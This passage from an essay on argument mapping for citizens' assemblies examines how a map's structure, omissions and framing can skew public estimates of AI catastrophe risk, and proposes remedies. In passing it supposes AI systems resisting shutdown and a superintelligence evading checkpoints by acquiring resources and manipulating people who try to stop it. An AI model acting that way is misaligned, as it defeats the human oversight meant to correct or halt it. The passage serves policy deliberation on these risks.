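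While drafting recommendations, members could note which premises each one depends on. In the Swiss assembly, five groups each worked on about four proposals, so at 20 minutes per proposal, this step would have taken each group about 80 minutes. Comparing notes among all the members might take another half hour, and each table would need one person to keep track of the map.

This step would also help members write conditional recommendations. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could meet before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do. For example, members might recommend that the government restrict a type of AI system if independent tests show it resisting shutdown. The map would show that some events make poor triggers. Adams and Brandt would draw opposite conclusions from a forced shutdown,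 so members would have to decide beforehand how officials should respond to one.

Shorter events need something simpler. Davies allows 4 to 16 hours for a community assembly of 15 to 50 people, which is enough for a 45-minute exercise on a single crux. The organisers could use a printed card with both experts' answers and a short guide for a facilitator who has no training in argument mapping. A community conversation of an hour or two has time for little more than the card. Several people at the village hall had impaired sight, which Davies hadn't planned for when he chose an activity based on pictures. A map of boxes and arrows would cause them the same difficulty, so the card should also work when someone reads it aloud.

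## How a mapmaker's choices can steer the reader

Hahn and colleagues argue that a text containing even moderately complex reasoning usually has no single correct structure, so two careful analysts can map it differently without either making a mistake. An assembly member who reads a finished map of Adams and Brandt's dispute may not realize that someone else could have mapped the same speeches differently.

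Suppose an expert tells the assembly, "Nobody can check what these systems want, and companies are racing to release them, so we're heading for an accident." One analyst links the two premises with a bar, because racing is only dangerous if nobody has checked the systems. On that map, a critic who shows that companies aren't racing defeats the whole argument. Another analyst gives each premise its own arrow, because either might be enough to cause an accident, and the same critic then removes only half the support. The expert's words fit both maps, and the expert may never have thought about the difference.

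The notation brings in further assumptions. IBIS requires the mapmaker to start with a question, Toulmin's scheme requires them to look for a warrant, and Dung's graphs have arrows for attacks but none for support. Hahn and colleagues considered designing a notation around the way scientists write, but it would not necessarily be more neutral, since it would have no single true structure to match either. They also left out long passages about why a study was worth doing, because they wanted to record the evidence for particular claims. That makes sense for a question about how people understand risks, but in the dispute over AI, people also disagree about which questions are worth asking.

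Experiments since the 1970s suggest that readers often can't tell what a map has left out, which makes these choices matter more.

### How readers respond to missing and divided branches

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this with a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. Their tree showed why a car might not start. It had six named branches (the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw one with three named branches removed.

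People who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". When the researchers removed the branches for the starting system, ignition and vandalism, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but readers gave 14%. When they instead removed the battery, fuel and engine branches, it should have risen to about 61%, but readers gave 23%. Readers moved most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. Professional car mechanics also made this error, and asking readers to consider whether the tree was complete only partly corrected it. In another experiment, dividing one branch into two made people think the problems it covered were more common.

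Later researchers also found that readers give too much weight to the visible branches, but they disagreed about the cause. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), who studied hospitality professionals, thought that causes missing from the list don't come to mind. Hirt and Castellan (1988) suspected that readers also reinterpret the labels. Someone who can't find "ignition" might count an ignition fault under "battery".

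Tversky and Koehler (1994) showed that the wording of a question can have a similar effect without any diagram. Stanford students attributed an average of 58% of deaths in the United States to natural causes when the question treated these as one category. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%. Psychologists call this division "unpacking". Redelmeier and colleagues (1995) found the same effect in doctors assessing a woman with abdominal pain. Doctors who saw two possible diagnoses gave a 50% chance that neither was right. Doctors who saw three more diagnoses gave those three and the remaining possibilities a total of 69%.

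Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that unpacking can also lower an estimate when the named examples are unusual. A map that divides "AI catastrophe" into several strange-sounding scenarios might therefore make catastrophe seem less likely.

Fox and Clemen (2005) proposed that people start by dividing the probability evenly among whatever categories they see, and then don't adjust far enough. This explanation doesn't depend on memory. The bias was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Sonnemann and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern in prediction markets on basketball and football, where traders' mistakes could cost them money.

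Participants in these experiments estimated probabilities, whereas many argument maps show only reasons, so the effects may not be the same size for those maps. But most citizens know less about AI than mechanics know about cars, so they are unlikely to be better at noticing what a map omits.

### The question at the top and the definition of catastrophe

The question at the top of a map determines which arguments belong on it. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct another popular sceptical argument, the Argument from Human Frailty. Its premise is that AI could cause an existential disaster only through human failings such as carelessness or malice. Its conclusion is that society, which has good reasons to reduce those failings anyway, has little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

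Like the Distraction Argument, this argument would be out of place on a map about how likely a catastrophe is, but central to one about where to spend money on safety. Leaving it off the first map would also remove the replies to it. Swoboda and colleagues reply that working out which human failings matter may require research on takeover scenarios, and that the argument becomes trivial if every possible disaster counts as a human failing.

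Changing the question can also change how divided the experts look. The two groups in FRI's study were far apart on existential catastrophe by 2100 but fairly close on a wider set of harms over a thousand years. An organiser could truthfully use the first result to show a deep split or the second to show near agreement.

The definition of catastrophe has a similar effect. Suppose Adams thinks that in two-thirds of the cases behind the 30% estimate, people would survive but have no control over their future. A map that counts only extinction would put Adams at 10%. The gap with Brandt would shrink from 29.5 percentage points to 9.5, although neither had changed their mind.

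Published sources differ in which outcomes they count. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Swoboda and colleagues themselves use "existential risk" only for extinction, although they note that philosophers also include permanent collapse and dystopia. FRI counted a collapse but not a loss of control, and Carlsmith counted humanity's permanent loss of power. An assembly that compared figures from these sources would be comparing estimates of different events.

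*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) shows how much other common labels can imply. "Long term" flatters the people who apply it to themselves, while "near term" can make people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that biased policing isn't a safety issue for the people it affects. A sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study put scare quotes around the "risk-concerned" camp's name because they were concerned about the risk too.

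### The number of steps

Mapmakers can also change the apparent risk by choosing how many steps to show. Suppose a map shows six steps that must all happen before a catastrophe, and a reader gives each step an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Another map shows six safeguards that must all hold if humanity is to survive. If the reader gives each a 90% chance of holding, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. A reader could find every figure on both maps reasonable and still get an estimate of the risk nearly twice as high from the second.

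Participants in FRI's study disagreed in this way. Some thought extinction looks conjunctive, meaning that many things would have to go wrong together, while others thought non-extinction does, because many things would have to go right.

Dividing the steps further makes the problem worse. If a mapmaker splits each 80% step into two, the halves should get about 89% each, because 0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8. The research on unpacking suggests that readers won't raise their estimates that much. If they give all 12 smaller steps 80%, the calculated chance of catastrophe falls from 26% to 7%.

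Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this kind of error the "multiple-stage fallacy". One of his examples is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was too low, but Yudkowsky says such calculations can go wrong because people forget to assume that the earlier stages have already happened when they estimate a later one, are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and overlook other routes to the same outcome.

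The first mistake can have a large effect. In a hypothetical example, the world is equally likely to be careless about AI, in which case each of the six steps has a 99% chance, or careful, in which case each has a 61% chance. Each step then has an 80% chance overall. But each step that happens makes it more likely that the world is careless, so the chance of the next step rises, from 80% for the first to 96% for the sixth. The chance of all six is about 50%, almost double the 26% that comes from multiplying six 80% chances together.

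A shared cause has the opposite effect on the map of safeguards. If each safeguard has a 99% chance of holding in a careful world and 81% in a careless one, the average is still 90%, but the chance that at least one fails drops from 47% to 39%. The other map now gives 50%, so the order of the two has reversed.

Multiplying the estimates is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, as Carlsmith's did. Yudkowsky's objection also applies to people who expect a catastrophe. Nate Soares, whose estimate was the highest among Carlsmith's reviewers, argued in a 2022 post that AI is likely to lead to ruin because so many things would have to go right to avoid it. A long list of conditions for survival can make the estimate of survival too low in the same way.

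Removing the steps doesn't solve the problem either, because people judge chains of events badly without them. Bar-Hillel (1973) found that people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red (a 48% chance) than on drawing one from a bag that is half red (a 50% chance). People also underestimated the chance that at least one of several unlikely things would happen. Someone who looked at six safeguards that must all work, each 90% reliable, would probably feel safer than they should unless they did the multiplication.

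When asked directly, the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises gave a higher overall probability than their answers on the individual steps imply. That fits the multiple-stage objection, but nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth. A mapmaker could ask each expert for both and then ask them to explain any difference.

The arithmetic depends on a more basic disagreement about whether one working safeguard is enough. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a third sceptical argument, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which says that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. They could decide not to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid fully automating the economy, deny it weapons of mass destruction, or shut it down. With six such chances, each independently 90% reliable, the risk is one in a million if any one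 of them is enough and 47% if all six have to work.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence could get resources without people's help and manipulate those who tried to stop it. One cause could then defeat several safeguards at once. The mapmaker should give this question its own box, because choosing between "any one" and "all six" changes the result far more than adjusting the individual 90% estimates.

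### Whose arguments enter, and how many boxes they get

A mapmaker who works only from published texts will miss some of the experts' views. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, points out that many ideas in the field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Interviews can fill some of those gaps, but only with the views of people the mapmaker chooses to approach. Swoboda and colleagues went to newspapers and blogs for the sceptics' arguments, then judged that the Distraction Argument was largely unsupported. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A reader would want to know about that affiliation, although it doesn't make the analysis wrong.

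The mapmaker must also decide whether two similar points count as separate arguments. AI Impacts could have combined several of its ten arguments. Koçak and colleagues themselves chose which optimistic and pessimistic arguments to place under the same question.

Fox and Clemen's findings suggest how a map's layout might affect an assembly's estimates. Suppose a member thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance, but gives one-third weight to an even split among the map's boxes. If the map has one box for catastrophe and one for no catastrophe, the member's answer will be about 23%. If it divides catastrophe into misuse, misaligned goals, a race between companies and a gradual loss of control, but leaves "no catastrophe" whole, the answer will be about 33%, even though the member has learned nothing new. The one-third weight is invented for this example, and a member who ignored the layout would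 answer 10% with either map.

A mapmaker could produce the opposite effect by dividing up the ways things might turn out well. Giving each side the same number of boxes would hide any real difference in how many distinct arguments the two sides have, even though it would look fair. A safer rule is to divide both sides' arguments to the same level of detail and mark the boxes that share evidence.

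### When two camps are too few

Most of the maps and studies of AI risk compare people who expect a catastrophe with people who doubt it, but writers on AI often divide people differently. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, contrasts researchers who work on problems such as privacy and bias with those who work on alignment, though both groups want to prevent harm. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* describes people who fear extinction and people who want to speed up AI as followers of related philosophies. It uses the label TESCREAL, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined to criticise a group of overlapping movements. A map built around that label would place people with opposite views on the pace of AI close together.

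Other accounts describe more than two camps. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) describes "at least three extremes": people trying to prevent doomsday, Marc Andreessen's call to build AI as fast as possible, and the firmly negative view of Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. Schneier also counts three in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide that the American broadcaster NPR published in September, presents a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides. The six people in its illustration include Gebru, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

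A two-camp map can leave out positions like Gebru's. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru calls claims about existential risk overblown and says that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Gebru argues that technology leaders market unreliable systems as superintelligent, and lobby to regulate themselves so that they can avoid liability under existing laws.

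Gebru and Andreessen would presumably both be sceptics on FRI's question. Andreessen also warned that regulation could protect established AI companies, in his case from start-ups and open-source competitors. But Gebru wants the law to hold companies responsible for the harm they cause, while Andreessen wants everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can". An assembly that saw both listed as sceptics could easily conclude that people who doubt AI will cause extinction also oppose regulation.

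Someone may also think the question at the top is the wrong one to ask. Bristow and colleagues describe critics who want people who worry about extinction to acknowledge that talking about it benefits technology companies, whether or not the worry is justified. Such talk can make the companies' products sound powerful, attract investment and draw attention away from copyright and surveillance. This argument doesn't depend on the probability of extinction, so it can't have an arrow to the box for that probability. If the mapmaker leaves it out for that reason, the map will show only the views of people who accept the question.

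The map would also leave out some people's main concern. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the writer Jasmine Sun describes a growing group of "AI populists", who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate power at everyone else's expense. In the United States, they have mainly protested and voted against data centres. Sun thinks the anger will continue until people feel they will share in the gains. A better estimate of the risk in 2100 wouldn't address that complaint.

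Bristow and colleagues worry that sorting people into two camps can help create the division. Research on political conflict suggests that when opinions line up closely with groups, people stereotype one another more and hear fewer unusual combinations of views. Nobody appears to have tested whether a two-column map of AI risk has this effect. A crux map that showed only differences would also hide the substantial agreement that Bristow and colleagues found between the AI ethics and alignment communities. For example, the two communities largely agreed that technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously and that governments need stronger rules.

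### The case for a bounded question

A map still needs a bounded question, because without one the mapmaker cannot decide what is relevant. Hahn and colleagues could map only a small part of the literature, even on the narrow question in their pilot. A map of "What should society do about AI?" would have to cover copyright, schools, electricity and war, and would be too large to use in an afternoon.

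FRI needed an ultimate question with a yes-or-no answer to measure value of information. A bounded question also makes it harder for experts to avoid criticism by changing the subject. If Brandt objects to Adams's forecast and Adams replies that companies have too much power, a facilitator can point out that the reply doesn't answer the objection.

The critics' arguments may also depend partly on the bounded question. Bristow and colleagues think the ethics and alignment communities disagree in part because they differ on how likely AI is to escape human control. These estimates affect their views on how urgent the problem is, how to divide resources and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. Proof of a 20% chance would make it harder to dismiss talk of extinction as marketing, while a chance of practically zero would make the complaint about distraction much stronger.

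But Bristow and colleagues also find differences in values. They associate alignment research with protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and AI ethics with giving priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Those differences would remain even if everyone agreed on the forecast. A bounded map is therefore useful for the question it covers, but the organisers shouldn't assume that everyone whose view it leaves out has a low estimate of the risk. They should also let critics challenge the choice of question before the assembly starts using the map, since a member who objects halfway through will seem to be delaying everyone.

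### Possible remedies

Organisers could catch some mistakes with little effort by having each side approve the map before members see it. In FRI's study, for example, someone in the concerned group would probably have noticed what was missing from the sceptics' summary of that group's case. The main drawback is that approval takes experts' time, and an expert who is unhappy with the exercise could delay it by refusing to approve anything. To avoid that, organisers could set a deadline and publish any remaining objections beside the map.

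Approval also protects only the people the organisers ask. Adams and Brandt could both approve a map that leaves Gebru out. This remedy is untested, since Hahn and colleagues' pilot stopped before rival researchers were due to check the map.

Another option is to give members several maps with different questions at the top, such as how likely a catastrophe is, who should be liable for harm from AI, and how fast development should go. The same premise could then appear in different places. For example, the premise that nobody can check an AI system's goals would support Adams's forecast on the first map and might support strict liability on the second.

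Showing members several maps would take more staff time and leave less time for each map. Three half-hour sessions would take an hour and a half. Members might still treat the first map they saw as the main one, so organisers could vary the order between tables. FRI's results show that different questions can reveal agreement that one question hides, but there seems to be no trial of whether citizens can keep several maps in mind.

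Mapmakers could also list the arguments they leave out. Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals, but put a numbered note in the reference list wherever one was missing, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. Similarly, a short panel headed "not on this map" could name each omitted argument, who makes it and why it isn't there.

The panel would take little time to write, although the mapmaker would still have to decide which omissions to mention. In Fischhoff and colleagues' experiments, asking people to think about what was missing improved their estimates but didn't fully correct them. The research on unpacking suggests that naming the omitted arguments will work better than a box marked "other arguments", because people give more weight to possibilities they can see. The panel could still make the omitted arguments look minor, so a facilitator should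 ask members whether any of those arguments belong on the map.

Letting participants edit the map could bring in arguments that neither the experts nor the staff had considered, but it would also need the most supervision. Moderators would have to tidy up posts, as in the Italian experiment, and stop an energetic group from filling the map with variations on one point. If readers give weight to the number of boxes, the group with the most free time would have an advantage. Several trials have tested whether people can add to maps, but none measured whether editing made the result less biased. Participants may also share a blind spot, as the mechanics did.

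The most informative remedy would be to compare rival maps in a randomised trial. Two teams would separately map the same speeches, and researchers would randomly assign one map or the other to people recruited by lot. A third group would read the speeches. Everyone would estimate the risk, say what the government should do, and list any important arguments they thought were missing. The researchers could also remove one branch from some copies, as Fischhoff and colleagues did, to see how many readers noticed.

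If individual estimates vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, such a trial would need about 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two maps. It would need more than 560 per group to have the same chance of detecting a five-point difference. That is too many for one assembly to recruit, but a university or funder could run the trial once for a map that many assemblies planned to use.

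None of the published trials described earlier compared rival maps of AI risk in this way. If maps from two competent teams left readers ten points apart, organisers would have good reason to show members both maps and ask the teams to explain the difference.
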